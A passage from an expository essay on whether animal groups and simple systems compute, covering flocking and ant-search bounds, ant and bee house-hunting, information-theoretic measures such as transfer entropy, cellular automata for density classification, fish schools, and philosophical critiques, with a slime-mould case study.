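*v*ₖ ← (1/|*N*ₖ|) Σ *v*ᵢ (summed over *i* in *N*ₖ), then *x*ₖ ← *x*ₖ + *v*ₖ.

Chazelle proved that the birds always settle into flocks whose membership no longer changes. His upper bound on the time this takes is a *tower of twos* whose height grows with log *n*. Towers of heights 1 to 4 equal 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and a tower of height 5 has 19,729 digits. He also constructed flocks that take that long to settle, so the bound cannot be improved.

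The construction starts with two flocks that approach each other at a slight angle. When they merge, their sideways motions almost cancel. The remaining sideways motion comes from small differences between birds in the same flock, which averaging has been shrinking exponentially since before the merger. The new flock therefore drifts sideways extremely slowly and takes exponentially longer to meet the next one. Each merger doubles the flock's size, so *n* birds allow about log *n* such delays.

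Chazelle says that no real flock will come anywhere near this limit, and that his models may have little to do with actual birds. He aims to develop mathematical tools. His result is also about when the birds settle, and he doesn't identify a question to which their final headings are the answer. A proof that a group settles is therefore not enough to show that it computes. Robots pulled into a cluster by physical attraction also settle, and that alone wouldn't show that they compute. Chazelle warns that modellers can easily "discover" functions that they built into the model.

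Ofer Feinerman and Amos Korman start from a definite problem. Suppose *k* ants leave a nest on a square grid to look for food at an unknown distance *D*. About 2*D*² points lie within *D* steps of the nest, and *k* ants can check at most *k* new ones at each step. No ant can reach the food in fewer than *D* steps either. The search must therefore take a time of at least the order of

*D* + *D*²/*k*.

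If *D* is 100, this expression is 10,100 for one ant, 200 for 100 ants and 101 for 10,000 ants. So extra searchers help a lot until there are about *D* of them, and very little after that.

Feinerman and Korman, with Zvi Lotker and Jean-Sébastien Sereni, proved that ants can match the bound, up to a constant factor, without communicating during the search. Each ant walks to a random point, searches in a spiral around it and returns to the nest, trying greater distances over time. But it needs to know roughly how many ants are searching to divide its time well. If the ants know nothing about *k*, every algorithm is slower than the bound by a factor that grows faster than log *k*.

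Feinerman and Korman turn this into a lower bound on memory in *Memory Lower Bounds for Randomized Collaborative Search and Implications for Biology* (2012). Each ant needs at least on the order of log log *k* bits to keep the slowdown well below log *k*. The ants do not interact during the search, so any collective computation would have to happen earlier, for instance if they estimated their number by meeting one another in the nest.

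### How ants and bees choose a nest

House-hunting is the best-studied case in which insects have to agree. Rock ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in fragile places such as hollow acorns and rock crevices. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes how they find a new nest when theirs is damaged. A scout that finds a suitable site returns and leads one nestmate to it, which biologists call a *tandem run*. The recruit inspects the site and may then start leading others. Ants recruit faster to better sites, so those sites gain ants more quickly.

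Each scout also tracks how many nestmates are at the new site, probably by how often it bumps into them. *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality* reports that this takes about two minutes. When the number passes a threshold, called a *quorum*, the scout stops leading tandem runs and starts carrying nestmates. *Migration control* reports that carrying is about three times faster. The better site tends to reach its quorum first, and the carriers then bring in most of the colony. The quorum can change, for example when the move is urgent.

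Ants can tell by observation alone whether a site has reached a quorum, since each ant has to count only up to a fixed limit. No ant needs to compare the two sites or find out how many nestmates favour each. The colony compares the sites through a race between their two populations, and it may split if both sites reach a quorum at about the same time.

Honeybee scouts looking for a home recruit differently, by returning to the swarm and performing a *waggle dance*, whose angle and duration indicate the direction and distance of a site. A scout dances more for a better site, so more bees go to see it. Each scout dances less with each visit, and support for a poor site fades unless new scouts take it up. As in ants, enough scouts at one site form a quorum, which leads the scouts to prepare the swarm for flight.

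Bees also discourage one another from dancing for rival nest sites. For *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2012), Thomas Seeley and colleagues offered swarms two identical nest boxes and marked the scouts that visited each box with a different colour. Scouts from one box butted their heads against bees dancing for the other and gave a short, buzzing *stop signal*, which made the dancers more likely to stop. The team's mathematical model suggests that this prevents deadlock between two equally good sites.

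Stop signals work much like the three-state protocol. A scout for one site turns a dancer for the other into an undecided bee, and dancers recruit undecided bees. But the bees are solving a different problem. If one scout finds an excellent site after ten have settled on a mediocre one, a protocol for approximate majority will usually discard the better site. A swarm can still choose the better site, because scouts for that site dance more. So the proof for the three-state protocol does not apply to bees without further work.

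### What the house-hunting theorems cover

*Distributed House-Hunting in Ant Colonies* (Ghaffari, Musco and colleagues, 2015) defines a problem and a model for how *Temnothorax* ants choose a new nest. A colony of *n* ants has *k* candidate sites, each either suitable or unsuitable. In every round, each ant searches a random site, revisits a site it knows, or goes to the old nest, where it may recruit a nestmate or be recruited. The colony succeeds if all the ants end up in the same suitable site and stay there.

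Their first theorem gives a lower bound on the number of rounds that any algorithm in this model needs. Suppose only one site is suitable. An ant that does not know the site's location can learn it only by searching or by being recruited, and in any round it fails to do so with probability at least 1/4. After *r* rounds, an average of at least *n*/4ʳ ants therefore still do not know the location, so the colony needs at least on the order of log *n* rounds. This result describes how the minimum time grows with colony size, but we can learn little from it about a colony of realistic size, because the explicit bound in the proof is less than one round for 200 ants.

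Ghaffari and colleagues then prove that two algorithms solve the problem with high probability. In the first, ants keep recruiting to a site until its population falls, then abandon it. This takes on the order of log *n* rounds, so no algorithm can be faster by more than a constant factor. But the ants have to count exactly and act in step, and Ghaffari and colleagues doubt that real ants do.

In the second algorithm, an ant recruits with a probability equal to the share of the colony at its site. Each round of recruiting changes a site's share *p* by roughly *p*(*p* − Σ*p*²), where Σ*p*² is the sum of the squares of all the shares. Suppose two sites have 60% and 40% of the ants. Then Σ*p*² is 0.52, so the larger site gains about 5 percentage points and the smaller one loses as many. The lead keeps growing until one site has all the ants, which takes at most on the order of *k* log *n* rounds.

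Neither algorithm chooses the better of two suitable sites. If the north and south sites are both suitable, the second algorithm favours whichever attracted more ants at the start. Real colonies usually choose the better site, and biologists have compared their choices with those of single ants. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest making the probability of recruiting depend on site quality, and they expect the second algorithm to tolerate noisy counts and a few faulty ants, but they leave both ideas unproven as directions for further work.

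### Do real ants follow the rules?

A proof about a model applies to ants only as far as the ants resemble the model. One way to check this is to measure how an ant's behaviour depends on the number of nestmates at a site. In the second algorithm, the probability of recruiting rises linearly with the site's population, but in real colonies the probability of switching to carrying rises sharply around the quorum. Ghaffari and colleagues leave this switch out because carrying is only about three times faster, which does not affect how the time grows with *n*. The omission is reasonable for their theorem, but the theorem therefore does not explain what the quorum does for the colony.

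An experimenter could distinguish the candidate algorithms more clearly by quietly removing a quarter of the ants from a popular site. Under the first algorithm, the remaining ants should abandon the site at their next count. Under the second, they should keep recruiting but less often. If they follow a quorum rule and enough ants remain, they should carry on as before.

The models also assume that all ants are alike. *The influence of the few* reports that a stable "oligarchy" controls the flow of information in house-hunting ants. If the same few ants lead most tandem runs, then the ants are not all equally likely to recruit each other. The theorem might still hold, but someone would have to prove it again for unequal ants.

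To find such differences, biologists need to follow individuals. For *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, researchers glued a radio tag to every worker in six colonies of 80 to 200 workers and offered each colony three new nests. They tested a rule under which an ant accepts any site that exceeds its own threshold and otherwise keeps looking. The rule was sufficient to explain the colonies' choices, but other rules might produce the same choices.

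The bound of order *k* log *n* is an upper limit with an unspecified constant, so timing a single emigration cannot refute it, whether the emigration is fast or slow. To test the bound, biologists would have to vary the number of sites and the colony size over a wide range and measure how the time grows. Few *Temnothorax* colonies are large enough to make logarithmic growth easy to distinguish from other kinds of slow growth.

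A biologist can use a lower bound without identifying the animals' algorithm, because the bound holds for every algorithm that fits the model. Feinerman and Korman point out that if experiments found ants searching nearly as fast as possible under the conditions of their model, biologists could use their theorem to infer something about the ants' memory. The experimenters would still have to check those conditions, especially that the ants do not communicate during the search. For *k* = 1,000 ants, log log *k* is only about three bits, so the theorem would imply a minimum memory that is very small for an insect that can find its way home.

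## Computing as storing, moving and combining information

A biologist who films ants or fish usually has only a record of where each animal was and when, with no proof about the rules they follow. Some physicists and information theorists think such a record can be enough to find computation in a group, even if nobody can name a user, a task or an algorithm. Computers store information, move it between their parts and combine it, so these researchers look for the same three operations in how a group changes from moment to moment.

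### Grouping pasts that predict the same future

The physicist James Crutchfield developed one version of this view, *computational mechanics*, out of work on turbulent fluids in the 1970s and 1980s. Its central rule, as Crutchfield (2017), in *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*, explains it, is to ignore any difference between two pasts that doesn't help to predict the future. Two pasts belong together if

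Pr(future | past 1) = Pr(future | past 2).

Each set of equivalent pasts is a *causal state*, although the definition concerns prediction and no experiment on causes is involved. *Software in the natural world* (2024) describes this grouping as a coarse-graining of the system's history. The causal states, with the probabilities of moving between them, make up the system's *ε-machine* (epsilon-machine). The paper *Computational Mechanics* proves that this is the smallest machine that predicts as accurately as the whole past would. Its memory, in bits, is the *statistical complexity*

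*C* = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*),

where *p*(*s*) is the share of time the system spends in causal state *s*.

Suppose an observer notes every minute whether a scout is walking (1) or resting (0). The scout never rests for two minutes in a row, and after a minute of walking it is equally likely to walk or rest. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* analyses this pattern as the *golden mean process*. Only the last minute helps with prediction, so there are two causal states, "just walked" and "just rested". The scout enters the second state only from the first, and does so half the time, so it spends 2/3 of its minutes in the first state and 1/3 in the second. Its statistical complexity is therefore about 0.918 bits. The next minute adds one bit of new randomness in the first state and none in the second, so the average is 2/3 bit per minute.

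Some simple comparisons drawing on *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) and *Information erasure lurking behind measures of complexity* (2009) show what the measure detects.

| Process | Causal states | Statistical complexity (bits) | New randomness per step (bits) | Information shared by past and future (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strict alternation, 0101… | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
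| Never two 0s in a row | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.252 |
| 1s only in even-length blocks | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.918 |

The coin has no memory because its past doesn't help predict its future. The last two processes store the same amount of information, but differ in how much of it an observer can recover from what happens later. If 1s come only in even-length blocks, the system has to track whether the number of 1s so far in the current block is odd or even, and anyone who watches until the next 0 can work out which it was. A minute of walking could follow either of the scout's states, so its later behavior often doesn't reveal which state it was in.

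Aguilar (2026), in *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?*, distinguishes this *intrinsic* computation, which a system performs by itself, from useful computation for an outside task. Aguilar applies the method to rows of tiny magnets, reading along the row instead of through time. If each magnet interacts only with its immediate neighbours, the row has at most two causal states, one for each direction the last magnet read can point. In this sense, magnets compute, as does nearly anything with a pattern. The method therefore measures how much a system stores and how it uses what it stores, but doesn't separate computers from other systems.

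This approach avoids the invented labels of Putnam's rock, because the machine comes from the statistics of the record. But the observer still decides what to record, and can't learn which nest a scout prefers from a log of walking and resting. The observer also needs a long record, or many repetitions, of a process whose statistics stay the same, and a single emigration provides neither.

### Storage, transfer and modification

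An ε-machine for a whole colony wouldn't necessarily show which ant informed which. In *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation*, Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008) therefore measure what happens each time one member updates its state, asking where an observer could have found the information to predict the update.

*Active information storage* is the part that the member's own past provides:

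*A* = *I*(past of *X*; next value of *X*).

*Transfer entropy*, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, is what another member *Y* adds to that:

*T*(*Y*→*X*) = Σ *p*(*x*′, *x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*′ | *x*, *y*) / *p*(*x*′ | *x*)],

where *x*′ is the next value of *X*, *x* is its past and *y* is the current value of *Y*. The sum runs over all combinations of the three.

Suppose scout X meets scouts Y and Z and adopts the majority opinion of the three. Each scout initially favors north or south with equal probability, independently of the others. An observer who knows none of their opinions has 1 bit of uncertainty about X's next opinion. X keeps its opinion three times out of four, so knowing its current opinion reduces the uncertainty to 0.811 bits, and storage is 0.189 bits. If the observer also learns Y's opinion, the outcome is certain when Y agrees with X, and north and south are equally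 likely when Y disagrees. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.5 bits, so the transfer from Y is 0.311 bits. Learning Z's opinion removes the last 0.5 bits.

Y and Z have equal influence, but Z appears to contribute more because the observer considered it last. Lizier and colleagues accept this and use both a measure that ignores the other sources and one that takes them into account.

They also calculate these quantities for single events, using one logarithm instead of the average, and the result can be negative. Say X favours north, but Y and Z favour south, so X switches. X's own opinion lowered the probability of a switch from 1/2 to 1/4, so storage at that moment is log₂(0.25/0.5) = −1 bit. The negative value means that an observer who relied on X's past would have been misled.

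For the combining of information, which they call *modification*, Lizier and colleagues add up the storage and all the separate transfers for an event:

*s* = *a* + Σ *t*(*Y*→*X*).

Lizier and colleagues take a negative *s* as a sign that the sources interacted, because it means that looking at each source by itself was misleading overall. This is the weakest part of the scheme. A scout that follows the majority combines three opinions, yet its *s* is never negative. When X switches, for example, *s* is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 bit. When all three scouts already agree, *s* is 1.415 bits, more than the single bit there was to predict. Lizier and colleagues acknowledge that the sum counts some information twice and call it a heuristic. Work on a better measure centres on synergy, the information that sources provide only when taken together.

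### Evolving a row of cells that votes

Researchers know every rule of a cellular automaton and can inspect every cell, whereas with animals nobody knows for certain what the right answer is or which rules produce it. Crutchfield and colleagues gave cellular automata a version of the majority problem called *density classification*. A ring of *N* cells, where *N* is odd, starts with a random mixture of 0s and 1s. Within 2*N* steps, every cell should become 1 if there were more 1s at the start, and 0 otherwise.

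Unlike the scouts in a population protocol, the cells can't move and meet. Each can read only its own state and those of three neighbours on either side, and has no memory beyond its current 0 or 1. The obvious rule, copying the majority of those seven cells, never succeeded in tests of 10,000 random starts. It produces solid blocks of 0s and 1s that then don't change.

A rule is a table with one output for each of the 2⁷ = 128 possible neighbourhoods, so there are 2¹²⁸ rules, far too many to try. Crutchfield and colleagues searched them with a *genetic algorithm*, which imitates natural selection. They began with 100 random rules and scored each on 100 starting patterns of 149 cells. The best 20 survived unchanged. Offspring replaced the other 80, each made by joining part of one surviving table to part of another and adding a few random changes. They repeated this for 100 generations, and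 ran the whole search 300 times.

Each search ended in one of three strategies. The table gives the success rate of one example of each strategy on random starts, which are hard because they have nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

| Strategy | Searches | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always give the same answer | 11 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Give one answer unless a large block of the opposite value is present, then expand it | 280 | 0.656 | 0.523 | 0.504 |
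| Use moving boundaries | 9 | 0.775 | 0.740 | 0.728 |

Expanding a block works on short rings because eight 0s in a row are more likely when 0s are in the majority. On a long ring, almost any starting configuration contains such a block by chance, so the block is weak evidence of which state is in the majority.

### Boundaries that carry information

Under the most successful rule in the table, the ring soon divides into white stretches of 0s and black stretches of 1s. The boundary stays still where black lies to the left of white, but where white lies to the left of black, a checkerboard of alternating cells forms and grows by one cell per step in both directions. The checkerboard covers the shorter stretch first and reaches the still boundary at that stretch's far end. The collision produces a new boundary that crosses the checkerboard at three cells per step and fills it with the colour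 of the longer stretch.

When a ring of 149 cells starts with a block of 60 white cells and a block of 89 black ones, the checkerboard has replaced all the white cells after about 60 steps and is then 120 cells wide. The fast boundary gains two cells per step on the checkerboard's other edge, so it catches up after another 60 steps. By about step 120 the whole ring is black, which is the correct answer.

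Crutchfield and colleagues call these boundaries *particles*. A particle can also store a result. If a white stretch of length *W* and a black stretch of length *B* lie between two still boundaries, their contest can end when two fast boundaries collide and leave a new still one. The new boundary lies 2(*B* − *W*) cells to the right of where the white and black stretches met, so its position records the difference between their lengths. That difference then affects contests with stretches further away.

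Errors arise in two ways. Sometimes the early sorting into stretches reverses the majority, so the particles give the wrong answer even though they compare the stretches' lengths correctly. Other times, islands of the majority colour lie inside the other colour and get cut off before they join up. This happens more often on longer rings, so the success rate drops.

To test whether the particles carry out the computation, the team modeled them without the individual cells. The models predicted a success rate of 0.775 for the most successful rule, which matched the measured rate. For most of its ancestors the predictions were within a few percent, although for one the models predicted 0.747 and the measured rate was 0.691. The models take the particles' starting frequencies from the automaton, so the comparison tests only what happens after the stretches have formed. Even so, the evidence is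 unusually good for a description of how a group computes, because the description predicts how often the group will be right.

Lizier and colleagues applied their measures to a similar rule and found storage in the solid and checkerboard regions, transfer along the moving particles and modification where particles collide. Another automaton, rule 54, gives figures that are easier to follow. At one point just before two particles merge, the cell's own past is misleading (−1.09 bits), but each neighbour supplies 2.02 bits, so *s* is 2.95. One step later, storage is −3.00 bits and the neighbours supply only 0.91 and 0.90, so *s* is −1.19. Researchers had long regarded particles as carriers of information, and these measurements quantify that role.

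### Why no rule is perfect

Later searches found better rules, including one that classified about 86% of starts correctly on 149 cells. But Mark Land and Richard Belew proved in 1995 that no two-state rule with a fixed neighbourhood classifies density perfectly on every ring. One way to see why is to ask what a supposedly perfect rule does in one step to a lone 1 surrounded by many 0s.

- If the 1 disappears, take a ring on which 1s lead by one only because of a lone 1 like this. Changing it to 0 reverses the majority, but after one step the two rings are identical, so the rule gives both the same answer.
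- If the 1 becomes several 1s, take a ring with a long block of 1s and many lone 1s, on which 0s lead by one. The lone 1s multiply, while only a fixed number of cells can change at the ends of the block. With enough lone 1s, the majority is reversed after one step, and the rule must then be wrong about either the old ring or the new one.
- If the 1 becomes exactly one 1, a ring with a single 1 will always have a single 1, and it never reaches all 0s.

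The restriction to one rule matters, because Henryk Fukś showed in 1997 that two very simple rules applied in succession always succeed. Under rule 184, each 1 moves one cell to the right if that cell holds a 0, like a car in traffic. After about *N*/2 steps the 0s and 1s alternate, except where two or more cells of the majority value stand together. Rule 232, a majority vote among three neighbouring cells, then spreads the majority value round the ring. The scouts' four-state protocol is similar, since opposite votes cancel and the remaining votes then convert everyone else. But as Crutchfield and colleagues point out, the cells need a central controller to count the steps and switch them from the first rule to the second.

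### A universal computer made of trivial rules

The cells can also differ from one another. In *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, Noronha (2026) assigned three rules in a repeating order to the cells of a row. Each rule uses only the states of the cell itself and its two immediate neighbours.

- Rule 36 makes a cell 1 only if both neighbours differ from it.
- Rule 37 does the same, and also makes a cell 1 if it and both neighbours are 0.
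- Rule 5 makes a cell 1 only if both neighbours are 0.

On its own, each of these rules soon produces a frozen or blinking pattern. Together they emulate rule 110, which Matthew Cook had proved to be universal, given a suitable starting row. The three-cell block 100 stands for 0, and 000 stands for 1. Three steps of the mixture equal one step of rule 110. For example, rule 110 turns a row of 1s into a row of 0s. In the mixture, every block starts as 000 and becomes 011, then 100, then 100 again, which stands for 0.

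Rule 110 treats left and right differently, but none of the three simple rules does. This asymmetry comes entirely from the order of the three rules, and alternating two such rules couldn't produce it. So someone who studied each kind of member separately could miss what the group can compute.

In simulations on rows of length 256 or more, the mixture settled into emulating rule 110 from between 91% and 100% of random starts, so it doesn't need a carefully prepared one. At first, different regions emulate the rule out of step with one another, and the walls between them drift until they collide and vanish. Random errors create new walls. The density of these walls grows with the square root of the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a hundredth reduces the density only to a tenth.

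Universality concerns what a row could compute if someone set its starting state properly. A row that started at random and has settled down under rule 110 is going through the steps of some computation, but its later states may not be the answer to any question. The same problem arises with living groups when we can measure only their information dynamics.

### Fish that turn round

Crosato, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish*, measured transfer entropy in real animals. They put groups of five rummy-nose tetras in a ring-shaped tank, where they could do little except swim forwards or turn back. In ten one-hour trials, the fish reversed direction together 455 times. The researchers filmed the fish at 50 frames per second and calculated how much one fish's heading, relative to another's, helped predict the other's next change of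 direction.

Transfer entropy was low while the fish swam steadily and peaked during the U-turns. Its average was highest at a delay of 0.12 seconds, which may reflect the time a fish takes to react. Fish that had already turned helped an observer to predict later turns. Fish that had not yet turned were misleading about those that were turning, because they suggested that the others would also keep swimming in the same direction. The first fish to turn was therefore the hardest to predict from the others, and the last was the easiest.

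Crosato and colleagues say they were the first to verify in a real biological system that information flow intensifies during collective turns. But some of this pattern would appear in any group whose members turn one after another, whatever made them turn. They also analysed the fish in pairs, so they could not separate a fish's direct influence on its neighbour from influence that passed through a third fish, or detect effects that only several fish produce together.

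### Influence, causes and tasks

Crosato and colleagues stress that transfer entropy measures how much an observer's predictions improve, which is not always how much one animal influences another. Suppose a lamp beside the tank is on or off at random each second, and one fish reacts to it a second later and another two seconds later. The first fish's behaviour perfectly predicts the second's, so the transfer entropy from the first to the second is 1 bit, even if neither notices the other. Taking the lamp into account removes the transfer, but the observer can do this only if they have recorded the lamp.

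Transfer entropy can also fail to detect real influence. If a scout always copies a partner that alternates strictly between north and south, the scout's own past is enough to predict its next opinion. The transfer entropy from the partner is therefore zero, even though the scout copied every opinion from the partner.

Experiments can settle such cases. Crutchfield and colleagues altered some of their rules so that the checkerboard could not spread. In an ancestor from generation 8, this made no difference to the success rate, but in one from generation 17, the rate fell from 0.595 to 0.54. The checkerboard began as a by-product and later became part of how the rule worked. Researchers can't alter a fish's rules in this way, but they have put robotic replicas among zebrafish and measured the response with transfer entropy.

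Even when information flow reflects real influence, more of it doesn't mean more computation. Lizier and colleagues measured an average transfer between neighbouring cells of 0.19 bits under rule 22, whose behaviour looks chaotic, and only 0.07 bits under the universal rule 110. Under rule 110, the flow was organised along well-defined particles, but they could see no such structure under rule 22. They say their framework isn't meant to determine what a system is computing.

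Measuring how a group stores, moves and combines information also doesn't show whether the result is any good. The block-expanding rules carry information round a ring of 999 cells but do barely better than chance. We can tell success from failure in the density task because Crutchfield and colleagues chose the question. The tetras turned spontaneously, with no predator or obstacle to avoid, so there was no right direction for them to find.

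An experimenter could show a threat to a single fish and compare the turns it then makes with its spontaneous ones. If the other fish respond in the same way to both, they are passing on only that a neighbour turned, not why. If they follow more readily when the threat is real, the flow between them carries information about the danger, and the school's turn can be right or wrong.

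## The case that groups do not compute

Sceptics argue that we can predict a group's behaviour without mentioning computation. A biologist who knew exactly how each fish responds to its neighbours could predict when the school will turn. In one of Ghaffari and colleagues' models of house-hunting ants, a formula for how each site's share of the colony changes is enough to predict the whole emigration. Sceptics doubt that we learn anything more about the ants by adding that the colony computed which site was more popular.

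This objection differs from Putnam's argument that a rock runs any program under suitable labels. The sceptic can accept that the labels for the ants are natural and still ask what those labels add, if the dynamics already explain everything the colony does.

### The steam engine governor

Van Gelder's argument about the governor is the best-known version. A steam engine has to run at a steady speed even though its fire and its load keep changing. Van Gelder imagined a computer that would do this by measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, calculating how far to move the valve, moving the valve and starting again. Each step handles a symbol that stands for something, and the steps come in a fixed order.

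The real governor uses two spinning balls on hinged arms. If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω is the engine's speed, then

d²θ/d*t*² = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/d*t*.

The first term is the outward effect of the spinning, where *n* is the gearing between engine and spindle. The second is gravity pulling the arms down, where *l* is their length, and the third is friction at the hinges. A second equation describes how ω changes with the valve, whose opening depends on θ. At any steady speed the arms settle where the first two terms cancel, so cos θ = *g*/(*l**n*²ω²). Arms half a metre long settle at about 38° if the spindle turns at 5 radians per second, and at about 57° at 6.

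The angle of the governor's arms affects the engine's speed at the same time as the speed affects the angle, so there are no separate steps of measuring and then calculating. Van Gelder thought the idea of one thing standing for another was too simple to describe this mutual dependence, and that the equations were the right explanation. Ant colonies show the same mutual dependence, since the number of ants at a site is both a cause and a result of recruiting.

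The argument works best against a narrow idea of computing. Van Gelder's target was the digital computer, and he later allowed that a dynamical process might be computational in some broader sense. Wolpert and Korbel's emulation condition permits continuous states and continuous time. Horsman and colleagues also dispute the example, because they think the height of the governor's collar does represent the engine's speed.

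An ant colony could still be computing even though dynamics can explain everything it does. The circuits in a laptop also obey differential equations, and a patient engineer could predict what appears on the screen from the voltages alone, but nobody concludes that the laptop isn't computing. The sceptic therefore needs some further difference between ants and laptops.

### Two critiques that disagree

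In *Computation as Organisation*, Witte (2026) shares the sceptic's complaint that scientists often call living things computers after the fact, without saying what in the cell is a symbol or an instruction. Witte therefore redefines computing, so that a system computes if it preserves certain relations among its parts or restores them after a disturbance. The system's state, *R*, may keep changing, but the set of these relations, *I*(*R*), has to stay approximately the same.

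Witte's example is the amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, which crawls towards a chemical by responding to how many receptors are active on each side of the cell. It can detect a difference of 0.026% across its length, which is only two or three receptors. The link between receptors and movement holds over four orders of magnitude of concentration, but fails when so many receptors are active that the difference between the two sides disappears. Witte says the computation has then ended, because the organisation has broken down, and doesn't count the failure as a wrong answer.

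To apply Witte's test to the five scouts, suppose all five have settled on the north site and an experimenter converts one of them to south. Under majority rule, the group always returns to full agreement on north. Under random copying, it does so only four times out of five, and otherwise all five scouts end up favouring south. So the test can distinguish two groups that looked equally settled. But it gives the same result for a group that has settled on the worse site, because correctness here means only that the organisation survives.

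The definition is also very broad. It could include the governor, which restores the engine's speed after a disturbance, and a candle flame, which recovers its shape after a draught. Witte accepts that non-living things may compute, at least for a while, and admits that the framework doesn't define where one organised system ends and the next begins.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, instead keep the ordinary meaning of computation and deny that it is a feature of the physical world: "Computation does not happen in nature; it is described of nature". They build on Alexander Lerchner's view that computation always needs a "mapmaker" to decide which physical states count as which symbols. One of their examples is a gate that computes AND or OR depending on which voltage means "true". Swapping the labels similarly turns Solé and Delgado's simulated colony from a NOR gate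 into a NAND gate. In another of Bishop and Nasuto's examples, a chess program controls a strip of coloured lamps in an art installation, so what the program is doing depends on how people use it.

Philosophers such as Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski answer that computing is something certain mechanisms really do. Miłkowski adds that natural selection can give a mechanism its function without any interpreter. Bishop and Nasuto reply that selection favours mechanisms that help an organism survive, which doesn't settle what counts as an input or where one state ends and another begins. They also discuss Ryota Kanai's objection that a mechanism, unlike a map, doesn't need a mapmaker, and answer that somebody still has to decide which mechanisms belong to the same kind.

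That answer seems to prove too much, because somebody also has to decide which organs belong to the kind "heart", yet hearts pumped blood before anyone had decided. The gate example is also weaker when applied to groups. Swapping "true" and "false" turns AND into OR, but swapping "north" and "south" leaves majority rule unchanged, because the votes and the result change names together. An observer could get a different function by renaming only the votes, but would then be using two names for the same nest. Bishop and Nasuto themselves note that fewer interpretations fit a logical system as it becomes more complex, though they maintain that some choice always remains.

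The two papers agree that living things maintain their own organisation, and both reject the idea of inner symbols that carry meaning by themselves. They disagree about whether any of this is computing. Bishop and Nasuto discuss *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled organism that gradually stops contracting when touched repeatedly, because chemical reactions alter its touch receptors. They regard this as real learning, carried out by chemistry without computation. Witte finds computation in the broadly similar chemistry that steers *Dictyostelium*.

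They also disagree about borderline cases. Witte expects organisation to come in degrees, but Bishop and Nasuto follow the theoretical biologists Robert Rosen and Aloisius Louie, who argue that a living thing produces and repairs all its own working parts in a closed loop, and that a system either has such a loop or lacks it.

A sceptic about groups therefore can't rely on both views. If Witte is right, ant colonies compute, and so do many simpler things. Colonies compute only under a description if Bishop and Nasuto are right, but so do laptops, and we still need to know why the description suits a laptop so much better than a crystal. Bishop and Nasuto are mainly concerned with whether computation could produce consciousness, and someone could agree with them that it can't while still finding it useful to say that a colony computes.

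### A slime mould in a maze

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a good test for the sceptic because researchers have an equation for its behaviour and a proof about what the equation does. It is a single huge cell, not a group, but its network of tubes works without a central controller, and pieces cut from it fuse when they meet. In Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth's maze experiment, which Horsman and colleagues discuss, the mould usually found a short path between two pieces of food, but when two routes differed in length by only 2%, it took each about equally often.

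Bonifaci, Mehlhorn and Varma (2011), in *Physarum Can Compute Shortest Paths*, analysed a model that biologists had proposed for this. Each tube has a fixed length *L* and a thickness *D* that changes. One unit of fluid flows from one food source to the other and divides among the tubes as an electric current would, with a resistance of *L*/*D* in each tube. If *Q* is the flow through a tube, its thickness changes according to

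d*D*/d*t* = |*Q*| − *D*.

A tube thickens if its flow is greater than its thickness and thins if its flow is smaller.

Suppose two tubes join the food sources directly, one of length 1 and the other of length 2, and both start with thickness 0.5. The short tube has half the resistance, so it carries 2/3 of the flow and starts to thicken. The long tube carries 1/3 and starts to thin. These changes shift more of the flow to the short tube.

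A short proof shows that the longer of two tubes shrinks away. The quantity *L*₂ ln *D*₂ − *L*₁ ln *D*₁ falls at the constant rate *L*₂ − *L*₁. Because the total thickness approaches 1, *D*₁ can't grow without limit, so the quantity can keep falling only if *D*₂, the thickness of the long tube, shrinks towards zero. In the example, the long tube has about half a percent of the total thickness after 10 units of time. If the tubes differed in length by only 2%, reaching that point would take about 270 units, which may be one reason why real mould has trouble choosing between tubes of such similar length.

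Bonifaci, Mehlhorn and Varma proved that in every network the flow ends up on the shortest path, as long as every tube starts with some thickness and no other path is equally short. They described the mould as an example of a "natural computer".

Two of them later took a different view. In *Physarum-Inspired Multi-Commodity Flow Dynamics*, Bonifaci, Facca and colleagues (2020) accept Horsman and colleagues' definition of computing and conclude that the mould does not meet it. They point out that the mould's path depends on how much food the experimenters provide and how they spread the mould at the start. The path is also only approximately the shortest, and the results are hard to reproduce. The narrow corridors of the maze also steer the mould towards nearly straight connections. The theorem is about the equation, which they think describes at best part of what the mould does.

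The arbitrariness test also suggests that the mould does not compute. The mould's tubes carry its own fluid, so the flow looks more like the energy moving through a leaf than like a signal that something else could carry.

### Soap films

If someone dips a wire frame in soapy water, the film pulls itself into a shape whose area no small change can reduce. The sceptic argues that nobody calls soap films computers for minimising something, so a mould that does the same need not be one either.

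The mathematics strengthens this comparison. Bonifaci, Facca and colleagues multiply each tube's length by its thickness, sum the results over the network, and add the energy that the flow dissipates in the tubes. They prove that this total keeps decreasing until the model settles. In the example with two tubes, half the total starts at about 1.42 and falls to 1, which is the length of the short tube. A physicist could describe the model as minimising this total without mentioning a shortest-path problem.

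A system that minimises something can still compute. Hopfield's network recalls memories by lowering its energy. Even a soap film can take part in a computation. Suppose a planner sets pins between two glass plates to mark several towns, dips the plates in soapy water, and reads the film as a plan for a short road network. Horsman and colleagues would say that the planner is using the film to compute, provided the film's answers are reliable enough. They may not be, because a film can settle on a network that is longer than necessary.

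The film has no stake in the result, whereas a mould has to feed, and a better network may help it do so. If the mould's task is to feed safely, it should accept a longer path when the shortest one is dangerous. Bonifaci, Facca and colleagues cite experiments in which mould found paths of minimum risk. Someone who knew only that the mould minimises length would not have expected these results.

### Robots that clump

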